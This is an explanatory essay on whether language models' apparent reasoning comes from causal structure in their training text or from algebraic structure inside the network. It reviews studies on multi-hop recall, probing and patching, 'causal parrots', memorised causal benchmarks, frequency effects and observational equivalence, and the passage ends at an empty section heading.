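# Causal structure in text and algebraic structure in language models as sources of apparent reasoning

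## Next-token prediction and the puzzle of reasoned answers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, producing one token at a time and adding it to the text before predicting the next. The first phase of training scores the model only on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, not on truth, validity or inference. Yet the resulting models answer questions that seem to require reasoning. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat the emergence of such abilities from simple next-token training as a key puzzle. *Apparent reasoning* is a neutral name for output that looks as if inference produced it, whatever process actually did.

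The ability is less reliable when models have to recall the facts than when the prompt supplies them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested open models on questions that require combining facts, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The models' written-out reasoning was switched off, and the test kept only questions for which the model knew each fact separately. From memory, the models answered only 37–64% of two-fact questions correctly, and at most 12% of those requiring four or more facts. When the prompt supplied the facts, every model got every two-fact question right. That prompt also contained sixteen decoy chains, and its names were invented, so the models cannot have remembered the answers. An explanation of apparent reasoning therefore has to account for this difference.

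One explanation is that text carries traces of cause and effect, which a predictor can learn and chain together. Another is that training builds internal representations with algebraic structure, which a network can compute with. The two explanations are compatible, and a full account may well need both.

### Building and training a language model

The pieces of text are *tokens*: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. The philosopher Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as 50,257 tokens, with "induction" as number 14355. Some recent models have more than 200,000. The probability a model gives to a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it,

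$$p(x_1,\dots,x_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}),$$

and training, in the standard definition that *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out, looks for the parameters that make the training texts as probable as possible.

In practice this means lowering the *cross-entropy loss*, $L=-\sum_i p(i)\log q(i)$. The sum runs over the vocabulary, $q(i)$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $p(i)$ is 1 for the token that actually occurred and 0 for all others, so the loss is $-\log q$ of the actual token. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 on that token, and a model that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. An optimisation procedure, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change with each parameter and adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss is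 the same whether the 0.8 came from a memorised sentence, a loose association or a derivation, so a low loss does not by itself show how the model reached its prediction.

The network represents each token as a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. With only two, "cat" might be (0.9, 0.1), "dog" (0.8, 0.2) and "Tuesday" (−0.3, 0.9), so that words with similar uses lie close together. Gradient descent adjusts the values in real embeddings along with the network's other parameters.

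Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text, starting from the token's embedding. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it twice, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) lay out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

$$h'_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell=h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

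The state at any depth is the embedding plus everything earlier components have added. A final step turns the last state into probabilities for the next token.

The attention part moves information between positions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of a text that runs "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head, which is one kind of attention head, matches the second "cat" to the first, retrieves the token that followed the first, and raises the probability that this token, "sat", comes next.

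The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) part works on each position separately, with units called neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Let $x_1$ be 1 if "dog" has appeared and $x_2$ be 1 if "German" has. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ is then active only if both words have appeared, which is the condition for predicting "Hund" in a sentence about translation. Pietsch uses neurons of this form to show that networks can represent logical combinations of tokens, although the weights in real networks are almost never this simple.

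This first phase, on bulk text, is called *pretraining*. Developers usually then train the model on sample dialogues, so that it responds to a question with an answer instead of more questions, and on human ratings of answers. They often also train it on problems, such as sums, where a program can check the result and reward it. Because this later training can reward correct answers, it may contribute to a finished chatbot's good answers. Experiments on models that have only had pretraining are therefore a cleaner test of what prediction alone can do.

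A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. On the Jaws question, it might first write that Steven Spielberg directed the film, then that Spielberg was born in 1946, before giving the year as its answer. Each written token becomes part of the input, so the model can use the first step when it writes the second. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model can write as many steps as the problem requires, whereas a single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers however hard the problem is.

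### Causal graphs, groups and maps

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Air pressure affects both barometer readings and storms, so the graph has an arrow from pressure to each. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question about such a system. The first, *seeing*, covers questions such as how likely a storm is when the barometer reads low. The second, *intervening*, covers questions such as how likely a storm is if somebody pushes the needle down. The third, *imagining otherwise*, covers questions such as whether a storm that did come would have come if the pressure had stayed high.

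A low barometer reading is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down does not make a storm more likely. A table of past readings and storms cannot establish this on its own, because the same table would fit a world in which low readings caused storms. Text also contains reports of what people did and what happened next. Pietsch argues that language models infer causal structure from text, although they do not apply Pearl's formal calculus or construct the alternative cases that statisticians use to define causal effects.

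The algebra starts from *modular addition*, which wraps around at a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The twelve hours form a *group* under this operation, which means that the operation is associative (bracketing a sum differently doesn't change the result), there is an identity element (adding 12 leaves every hour unchanged), and every element has an inverse (adding 7 undoes adding 5).

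A map *preserves an operation*, such as addition, if adding two inputs and then mapping the sum gives the same result as mapping each input and then combining the results. Labelling each hour on a clock odd or even preserves addition. On a clock, 9 plus 5 is 2, which is even, as the sum of two odd numbers should be. This map loses most of the information about the hour, whereas mapping each hour to a turn of the clock hand loses none. Small networks trained on modular addition learn a map related to the second one. A map that loses nothing is useful because it reduces how much a network has to store. The addition table for a clock has 144 entries, but a network with twelve well-chosen representations and one way of combining them can produce any entry, including those it never saw in training.

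### Recall, shortcut and structured computation

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could be using *recall*, if that sentence or a close paraphrase was in its training text. It could be using a *shortcut*, a surface pattern that predicts the right answer in familiar cases but doesn't depend on the relation that makes the answer right. For example, "Dallas" and "capital" appearing in the same passage might be enough to make "Austin" likely. Or it could be performing a *structured computation*, an internal process whose steps match those of the problem, first finding that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

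The three give the same output on this prompt but different outputs on cases that are new to the model. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) proposes two kinds of edit to a test question. If the experimenter changes a number so that the right answer changes, a model that recalls the answer will tend to repeat the old one. If the experimenter only rewords the question, a model that works out the answer should still get it right, while one that recalls it may not.

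Shortcuts are harder to detect because a good one still works when a question is reworded. Pan and colleagues describe arithmetic experiments in which models treated operations as if their order did not matter. This worked for questions built on a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises. For questions that join two facts, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) introduced a test set that excludes entities that occur together in text, so that a direct association is less likely to supply the answer. Models still succeeded on some types of questions but did badly on others. In one line of work that Pan and colleagues review, performance fell by nearly a factor of three without the direct associations.

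A model can also reach one answer by more than one route. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt, using an approximate copy of the model with more readable parts. They found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" alongside a shortcut. In the original model, they then suppressed the activity that stood for Texas and switched on activity that stood for California, which they had identified from a prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento". It is hard to see how a memorised sentence about Dallas would produce that. Lindsey and colleagues present the case only as an existence proof, because their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) likewise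 allows that rules of thumb and exact calculation may coexist in one model.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish between memorisation, comprehension and reasoning. For them, reasoning requires a search whose length depends on the problem, so they classify *grokking* (a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen cases, long after a network has memorised its training cases) as comprehension. Yet a network that has grokked modular addition may be a clear case of structured computation. Whether to call such a process "reasoning" is a separate dispute.

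### Information a model holds and information it uses

To test whether a model represents Texas halfway through the Dallas prompt, researchers often use a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but later layers may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, one might decode the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word.

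Experiments have found that a model may make little use of information that a probe can read from it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which removing a property that probes read well, such as part of speech, from a model's representations could do little harm to its performance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from positions that no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, some positions could flip the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the internal features a probe relies on do not drive the behaviour that the probe predicts. For questions that join two facts,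 *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which the model retrieved the intermediate entity correctly but its higher layers often failed to use it. This may partly explain the poor memory scores in *ImplicitHop*.

Testing for use means changing something. In *patching*, a researcher replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another input. Millière and Buckner walk through the procedure with capitals:

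1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", which gives "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, with one component's activity replaced by the saved activity from the France prompt.

If the output moves towards "Paris", that component carries information the model uses to predict the capital. A common score is the share of the gap between the outputs on the two prompts that the patch closes. For example, if the probability of "Paris" were 0.02 on the Germany prompt, 0.90 on the France prompt and 0.68 after the patch, the score would be (0.68 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.75.

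Removing a piece of information by patching may leave the output unchanged because a second pathway carries the same information, so a null result does not prove that the model ignores it. According to Barez and colleagues, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically account for 60–80% of its variance. A patch that changes the output shows that a component matters but not what it represents, which is a reason to use probes and patching together.

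The research literature calls patching results "causal", with some justification. Millière and Buckner start from the account on which X causes Y if changing X while holding everything else fixed changes Y, and this applies to neurons as well as to barometers. But the claim that low pressure brings storms is about the world, while the claim that activity standing for Texas leads to the output "Austin" is about a network. A network could have equally orderly internals and still get the weather completely wrong. From here on, *causal* and *intervention* refer to relations and changes in the world. For networks, the terms are *patching* and what a model *uses*.

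### The argument in five claims

Whether the structure is causal or algebraic, the case for it as a source of apparent reasoning has the same form:

1. Text contains the structure.
2. Capturing the structure lowers the prediction loss.
3. Training finds internal representations that capture it.
4. The model uses those representations when it answers.
5. This use accounts for the reasoned look of the answers.

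Millière and Buckner discuss "world models", internal representations that keep a language model's output consistent with how the world works. They give two conditions for a model to form these representations, both close to the opening claims. The text must provide enough information, and the pressure to reduce the loss must be strong enough. They add that neither condition is guaranteed in advance, and in 2024 they saw little evidence that most existing models met them.

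Any step of the argument can fail. For example, a corpus might record that two things occur together without indicating which causes the other. This problem hardly arises for a network trained only on sums. That is one attraction of such experiments, but it also limits how far their results apply to models of ordinary text.

Learning to add might reduce the loss too little to matter. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of an addition, and learning to add would raise the model's probability for those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on each of them would fall from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average over all text would fall by only about 0.0002. Many patterns are easier to learn and reduce the average loss by more than that, and a shortcut that covers the common sums could achieve most of the reduction that addition would bring.

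Even where structure would improve prediction, gradient descent has to find it. In the modular addition experiments that Millière and Buckner describe, small transformers first memorised the training pairs and did poorly on unseen pairs while a general method formed internally. If training had stopped early, the networks would have relied mostly on memorised answers. A model may also not use a representation that does form, as the probing results show.

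The step from a model's use of structure to the reasoned look of its answer is the easiest to overlook. A model might reach "Austin" by way of Texas and then write an explanation whose form comes from the many explanations in its training text. The explanation would look reasoned and the answer would rest on a structured computation, but neither would be the reason for the other. Pan and colleagues list as an open question whether a written rationale faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision.

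## Causal claims stated in text and causal relations left to be inferred

Text can carry a causal relation in two ways. A writer can state it, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", or give information from which a reader could work it out. A set of medical records may never mention causes at all, only that some patients smoked for decades and later fell ill. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, list three kinds of remark that imply something about causes:

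- **Order in time.** If the smoking came before the cancer, the cancer did not cause the smoking.
- **Place.** A storm in California probably did not cause a flash flood in New York.
- **Counterfactuals.** "If it had not rained, the sidewalk would not have been wet" implies that the rain made the sidewalk wet.

A model can answer a question about a causal relation by recall if its training text states the relation. If no text states it, a right answer has to come from inference or a shortcut. Much of the dispute about causal reasoning in language models is over how many of their right answers concern relations that somebody had already written down. Large text corpora state many such relations because people pass on much of their causal knowledge through instruction, explanation and storytelling, as *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out.

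### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models can talk about causes correctly without having a causal model of anything. The argument has four premises:

1. The same causal fact can appear in measurements and in prose. A researcher can discover that altitude lowers temperature from readings taken in many cities, or look it up in Wikipedia.
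2. Language models train on the prose. The Pile, a public training corpus, includes over 6 GiB of text from Wikipedia.
3. In such prose, causal questions and their right answers go together. Zečević and colleagues call these patterns *correlations of causal facts*. A model that learns them lowers its prediction loss and often answers correctly.
4. Learning them requires no temperature readings and no grasp of the mechanism that makes mountains cold.

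A right answer about altitude therefore does not show that the language model has a causal model of the atmosphere. The argument also accounts for wrong answers, because text contains false causal claims and a model that repeats its training text will repeat some of them.

The *causal hierarchy theorem* extends the point about barometer tables to observational data in general, which can't answer questions about interventions without causal assumptions. A model in pretraining only observes text, but Zečević and colleagues think it could still learn the answers to such questions, because the text can contain those assumptions.

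Their example is a real correlation (r = 0.79) between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head, which national wealth probably explains. They describe it with a *structural causal model*: a causal graph plus an equation that gives each variable's value from its direct causes and some random input. In a simplified version every variable is 0 or 1. Let $Z$ stand for wealth and $E_1$ and $E_2$ for other influences, all three being fair coin flips. Chocolate consumption $X$ is high only if $Z$ and $E_1$ are both 1, and the number of laureates $Y$ is high only if $Z$ and $E_2$ are both 1. Then

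$$P(Y=1)=\tfrac14,\qquad P(Y=1\mid X=1)=\tfrac12,\qquad P(Y_{X\leftarrow 1}=1)=\tfrac14.$$

Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, because all of those countries are rich. But making a country eat a lot of chocolate, written $X\leftarrow 1$, would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter.

Suppose a second model has a single variable, $W$, whose value is the causal graph of the first. Anyone who observes $W$ learns that chocolate does not cause laureates, so the answer to the question about intervening is the base rate, a quarter. Zečević and colleagues call a model $M_2$ *meta* with respect to $M_1$ if observing $M_2$ is enough to answer questions about interventions in $M_1$. A sentence such as "wealth explains both" gives a reader the same information as $W$.

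They then conjecture that

$$f(Q)=A \iff f(Q)\ \text{minimises training error},$$

where $f$ is the language model's prediction, $Q$ is a question about an intervention in $M_1$, and $A$ is the answer that can be read off from $M_2$. In words, a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the fact and giving that fact was the best way to reduce the training error.

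This claim is much stronger than the claim that right answers prove nothing. To establish it, researchers would have to trace the causal facts in the training data and show that they are the answers with the lowest loss. Zečević and colleagues considered both steps infeasible or close to it, so they tested only the models' answers.

One set of questions asked about causal chains of up to ten variables, such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% of the 20 questions right. Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, got 50%, and Meta's OPT got 20%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got every question right, and so did GPT-3 once the prompt included a few worked examples. Zečević and colleagues discount both results, because GPT-4 may have trained on an earlier version of the questions and GPT-3 may have copied the pattern of the examples.

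These doubts are reasonable, but the chain questions still pose a problem for the conjecture because no text states that B causes E. A defender could reply that the general rule (causes of causes are causes) is a fact in the text, but would then seem to concede a good deal, since applying a general rule to new cases is close to what most people mean by inference. In another test, which used invented words such as "Quab" and "Wahrg", GPT-4 answered every question correctly when the prompt included worked examples.

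Zečević and colleagues suggest that learning from measurements is arguably what we mean by understanding, and that reading an article lacks this component. Not everyone will accept this philosophical premise. By that standard, most people do not understand that smoking causes lung cancer, since they have only read it or heard it from someone else. Where someone got a causal belief is a separate matter from what they can do with it.

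### Benchmarks that models had memorised

The parrots argument became more persuasive when researchers looked at the tests that language models had done well on. One was the Tübingen dataset, which contains 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. It was designed for statistical methods, which must infer from measurements which variable causes the other. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods on several public causal datasets. The models needed only the names of the variables, not the measurements.

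*From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kıcıman and colleagues also checked for memorisation. They gave GPT-4 part of the Tübingen data table, and it recovered 61% of the rest. This is hard to explain unless the table was in the training text. The result makes the dataset a poor test of inference, though it does not prove that GPT-4 used the memorised table to answer the causal questions. Zečević and colleagues also complained that the people who compiled the dataset did not guarantee its answers. One pair consists of the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk.

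Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, ran similar checks on standard causal graphs, some from the 1990s. Given only a graph's name, GPT-4 listed all the variables in the Cancer, Child and Alarm graphs. Given the name and the variables, it reproduced every arrow in the small graphs Cancer, Asia and Earthquake, but did worse on larger graphs. On four graphs published after the model's training data ended, it scored zero on both tasks.

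The same team tested how well a language model could build causal graphs when asked about their variables systematically. They measured this with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong and missing arrows. The model scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease, which suggests that memorisation had inflated the older results. The model still recovered part of the new graph, which it cannot have recalled as a whole because the graph did not exist when it was trained. It may have recalled individual relations, since the new graphs mix well-established relations with novel ones. We should not expect a perfect score on the Alzheimer's graph, because the five experts who helped to draw it disagreed substantially about which arrows belonged in it.

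### Counting causal claims in the training text

For most models, only the developer can check what the training text contained. Feng and colleagues studied OLMo 7B and BLOOM 7B, whose training corpora (Dolma and ROOTS) anyone can search. They counted how often a causal relation appeared in each corpus in phrasings such as "X causes Y", "X leads to Y" and "Y is a result of X". They then asked the models "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?"

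Dolma contains 13,652 statements that smoking causes lung cancer and 99 that lung cancer causes smoking. Across both corpora, correct claims were on average about twelve times as common as incorrect ones. A model could therefore do well just by repeating the more common claim.

The counts are rough. A phrase search also picks up sentences that deny the claim. When Feng and colleagues allowed other words between the words of the phrase, the search for "lung cancer causes smoking" returned a passage that described the types of lung cancer and then gave smoking as a cause.

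OLMo was more accurate on causal relations that its corpus stated more often. Feng and colleagues grouped the relations by number of mentions and correlated each group's average accuracy with its frequency. The Pearson correlation was 0.85 on six causal graphs about subjects such as obesity, sea ice and car insurance. On 814 well-attested relations from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from the web, the Pearson correlation was only 0.38 but the rank correlation was 0.95, so accuracy rose fairly steadily from one group to the next, though not in proportion to the number of mentions.

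There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, averaging within groups hides differences between individual relations, which tends to make a correlation look stronger. Second, BLOOM, given three worked examples, got the direction of the CauseNet relations right only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. OLMo scored 71% and GPT-4o 90%. BLOOM's correlations are therefore weak evidence about how a model learns the direction of causal relations.

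Frequency in real text goes along with many other things, so Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment:

1. They invented 100 causal relations between things that don't exist, with names such as "blaonge" and "goloneke".
2. They inserted statements of these relations into documents from Dolma, using 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 copies of each.
3. They *fine-tuned* OLMo on the documents, i.e. trained the finished model further.
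4. They asked the model about the relations.

Accuracy rose with the number of copies (a correlation of 0.97, but across only four frequencies). In another experiment, every correct statement appeared 1,000 times, and the researchers added between 0 and 1,000 copies of the reversed claim. The model answered "yes" to the correct statement less often as the number of reversed claims increased. Adding denials ("X does not cause Y") had a similar effect.

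This is good evidence that repeating a claim makes a model more likely to affirm it. The invented words had no other associations, so the model had little else to base its answer on. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that repetition is the only way a model could reach the answer about smoking. Texts that link smoking to lung cancer often report trials, death rates and what tar does to cells. A model that inferred the relation from this evidence would also do better on relations that people write about more.

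Frequency may also help a model form internal structure. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined when a linear map can approximate how OLMo gets from a subject to the matching object, for example from a task to the type of person who does it. For commonsense relations, the map's influence on the model's answers correlated at 0.42 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training text. So a frequency effect is compatible with the model having learned more structure than a list of stored sentences.

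Feng and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that models only repeat claims. Rain causes flooding in a monsoon, but light rain in a city with good drains does not. The researchers asked models about causal relations with and without a short scenario of this kind. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, affirmed 67% of one set of relations without a scenario and 21% with a scenario that made the relation unlikely. The model's answers changed with the circumstances described, though a scenario written to weaken a relation may hint at the expected answer.

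In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) also studied exposure. They asked seven open models whether each of more than 18,000 sentences from medical abstracts described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relation. Half the sentences came from the Pile and half from after 2024. One model, Qwen 7B, was right 32.8% of the time while reporting over 95% confidence. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues attributed the failures to a lack of structured representations of causes rather than to too little exposure.

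This does not necessarily contradict Feng and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Training on the statement that smoking causes cancer helps a model answer whether smoking causes cancer. It is less obvious why training on a sentence should help a model classify the kind of claim in that sentence.

### Order of mention and order in time

Joshi and colleagues tested whether a language model can infer causal relations that text only implies. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on fictional events with names like "event67", so that the model couldn't already know the answers. A program drew a random causal graph over 100 events and generated 40,000 short passages that fitted it. The passages contained sentences such as "event67 occurred prior to event71" but no causal claims. The researchers took the model's answer to be whichever of three statements it gave the highest probability: that X causes Y, that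 Y causes X, or that there is no causal relation between them.

In the first experiment, the training sentences always put the earlier event first. For pairs where X did cause Y in the hidden graph, the 7-billion-parameter model chose that answer 92.59% of the time when it was worded "X causes Y", but only 1.85% of the time when it was worded "Y is caused by X", which means the same thing. When the training sentences instead put the later event first ("event71 followed event67"), the figures were 0% and 100%.

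The verb made almost no difference. With neutral wording such as "X is related to Y", the split was 98.14% against 0.92%. The model had apparently learned only which event number tends to follow which, not how the events are related. The scoring may partly explain this result, because it used only the probability of the event number at the end of each statement. Versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters also relied on the order of the event numbers.

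Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile for 40 familiar causal relations and found that the cause came first in 60.77% of the places where cause and effect occurred close together. A model that relied on order would therefore do somewhat better than chance on ordinary text. The extreme result came from training sentences that all had the same order, and when the researchers reversed as few as 10% of them, the model relied on order much less. In the Pile the effect comes first about 39% of the time, so I expect this shortcut to matter mainly for relations that writers nearly always describe in one order.

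Mixing the order of mention allowed a fairer test of what the model could infer. The smallest Llama 2 gave these results:

| Information in the training sentences | Correct conclusion | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 76.85% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 28.70% | 33.3% |
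| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The model did well only on conclusions about the absence of a cause. The conclusion based on place is only a rule of thumb, since many causes act at a distance through intermediate events. Counterfactuals should have been the easiest route to a positive conclusion, because they almost state that X caused Y, yet the model did no better on them than guessing. Larger versions improved on the negative counterfactuals but not on the positive ones. The counterfactuals in the training data were stilted questions followed by "yes" or "no", and more natural sentences might have worked better.

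If X happened before Y, then Y did not cause X, but it does not follow that X caused Y. Concluding that it did is the *post hoc fallacy*. All three sizes of Llama 2 made this error more often than the one time in three expected from guessing, and the larger models made it more often than the smaller ones. When the only options were "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", the smallest model chose the causal claim 71.29% of the time.

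However, every pair in this test was a true cause and effect in the hidden graph, so the models answered correctly but without enough evidence. In ordinary text, guessing that an earlier event caused a later one may be reasonable, since writers often mention that one event followed another because they think the two are connected.

Joshi and colleagues weakened the fallacy by adding explicit statements about some of the pairs, such as "event6 does not cause event8". The model then tended to answer that there was no causal relation in pairs without such statements. These pairs were also true causes and effects, so the model may have just exchanged one default answer for another.

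Joshi and colleagues conclude that language models may not infer much causal knowledge beyond what their training text states. This seems fair for Llama 2, but the experimental design probably makes inference harder than necessary. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments, models tended to generalise better from information in the prompt than from the same kind of information in fine-tuning data. Joshi and colleagues chose fine-tuning because it is closer to learning from a large body of text. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a model learns in training than of what it can infer from a passage in its prompt.

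### Later tests on newer models

The models in these experiments are old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and even GPT-4o has had several generations of successors. Later studies have tested the same ideas, but mostly with other designs rather than by repeating the experiments.

Some studies support the parrots argument. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "level-1" causal reasoning, which reuses causal knowledge from the training text, from a human-like "level-2" kind. It tests models on texts made public only after the models were released, and they did considerably worse than on older benchmarks. This would be expected if the models relied on recall, though the newer questions may also just be harder. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, found that seventeen models were close to random at inferring causes from stated correlations. *Why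 LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly concluded that models can identify known relations from memory but fail to infer new ones from statistical evidence.

Sensitivity to order also appears in models more recent than Llama 2. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and others with different sentence patterns, and found that word order affected how well they identified causal relations. The sentences were in the prompt, so this weakness isn't confined to fine-tuning.

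*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) used stories written so that the chain of causes contradicted what the model would predict from its training. Accuracy fell a lot on these stories, even when the model could write out a chain of thought. But when the model first extracted a causal graph from the story and then answered from the graph, accuracy was very high whether or not the story matched those predictions. The model could evidently extract the causal relations from the text, but it tended to rely on recall when it did not build a graph first.

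Saklad, Chadha and colleagues ran the most demanding of the recent tests in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025). They collected 292 research papers, each centred on one causal diagram, removed the diagram and direct references to it, and asked models to reconstruct it from the text. The diagrams averaged 25 variables and 37 arrows. The ten models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average F1 score of 0.535, as judged by another language model.

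These errors differed from those that Joshi and colleagues had found in Llama 2. When a model identified a relation that was in the diagram, it got the direction wrong less than 1.1% of the time. Between 85% and 90% of the arrows that models proposed had some support in the text, but only 17–33% matched the diagram. The models mostly proposed plausible relations that were not in the papers' diagrams, and they missed many that were. Some of this mismatch must reflect authors' choices about what to include, which a reader could not be expected to guess.

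Scores were about half as high for the least explicit texts as for the most explicit ones. Saklad and colleagues measured explicitness by whether the text mentioned the variables, even indirectly, not by whether it stated the relations between them. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily reflect the difference between recalling or copying a stated relation and inferring an implied one. If a paper never mentions a variable, it may contain nothing from which to infer that variable's causes.

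Supplying the names of all the variables removed that difficulty but helped surprisingly little. With the names supplied, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.551 on a stricter comparison with the diagram, made without a judge. Saklad and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' main problem is causal reasoning. They also describe a human expert's attempt at the task, which they think shows that it is tractable. A larger comparison with human readers would make it easier to tell how much of the shortfall comes from failures of inference and how much from information that the papers left out.

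## Whether a reader of text can learn what an intervention would do

A model cannot answer a causal question from a text that lacks the necessary information, however well it reasons. According to one objection, text usually lacks this information. Different causal graphs can produce the same observations, so a learner that only observes cannot in general know what an intervention would do.

Suppose a person notes in a diary, for 100 days, whether they went for a walk and whether they were in a good mood:

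| | Good mood | Bad mood |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 40 | 10 |
| No walk | 10 | 40 |

These numbers fit a graph with an arrow from walking to mood. The person walks on a random half of the days, and their mood is good on 80% of the days with a walk and 20% of the days without one. The numbers fit the reversed arrow equally well. In that case, good moods come on a random half of the days, and the person walks on 80% of the good days and 20% of the bad ones. The graphs disagree only when somebody steps in:

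| | Walking affects mood | Mood affects walking |
|---|---|---|
| Good mood on days when the person happens to walk | 80% | 80% |
| Good mood on days when a doctor makes the person walk | 80% | 50% |
| Walks on days when a friend cheers the person up | 50% | 80% |

Next-token training on the diary cannot show whether walking affects mood or mood affects walking. After "Went for a walk", the best prediction under either graph gives "good mood" a probability of 0.8, with an average loss of 0.50. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) points out that two models of this kind give any sample the same likelihood, so a longer diary would not help. The diary may also leave out a common cause. If the sun shines on half the days, and walking and mood each independently match the weather on about 89% of days, the table is the same even though neither affects the other.

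*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that the causal hierarchy theorem covers almost all structural causal models, so the diary is not a special case. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) concludes from the theorem that, for almost any true model, some causal model built from neural networks reproduces all the observations perfectly but behaves differently under intervention.

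There are exceptions. If rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn, they may be unrelated overall but related on days when the lawn is wet, since a wet lawn without rain points to the sprinkler. Among graphs without hidden common causes, only one fits this pattern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. With continuous measurements, the shape of the noise can sometimes reveal which variable is the cause. Under standard assumptions, knowing the order of events leaves only one possible graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Results Concerning Statistical Distinguishability* explains. But those assumptions generally fail when a common cause is missing from the data, and text leaves out most causes.

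*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* gives a proof that fine-tuning and worked examples cannot reliably separate graphs with nearly identical descriptions. The proof assumes that training hardly changes the features a network computes, which may not hold for large models. The paper proposes asking a language model simpler questions, such as whether one variable changes when somebody sets another, and having a separate program infer the graph from the answers. Whether language models can answer such questions is in dispute, and the guarantee that the method works assumes that the model answers them correctly more than half the time.

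### Text that reports interventions

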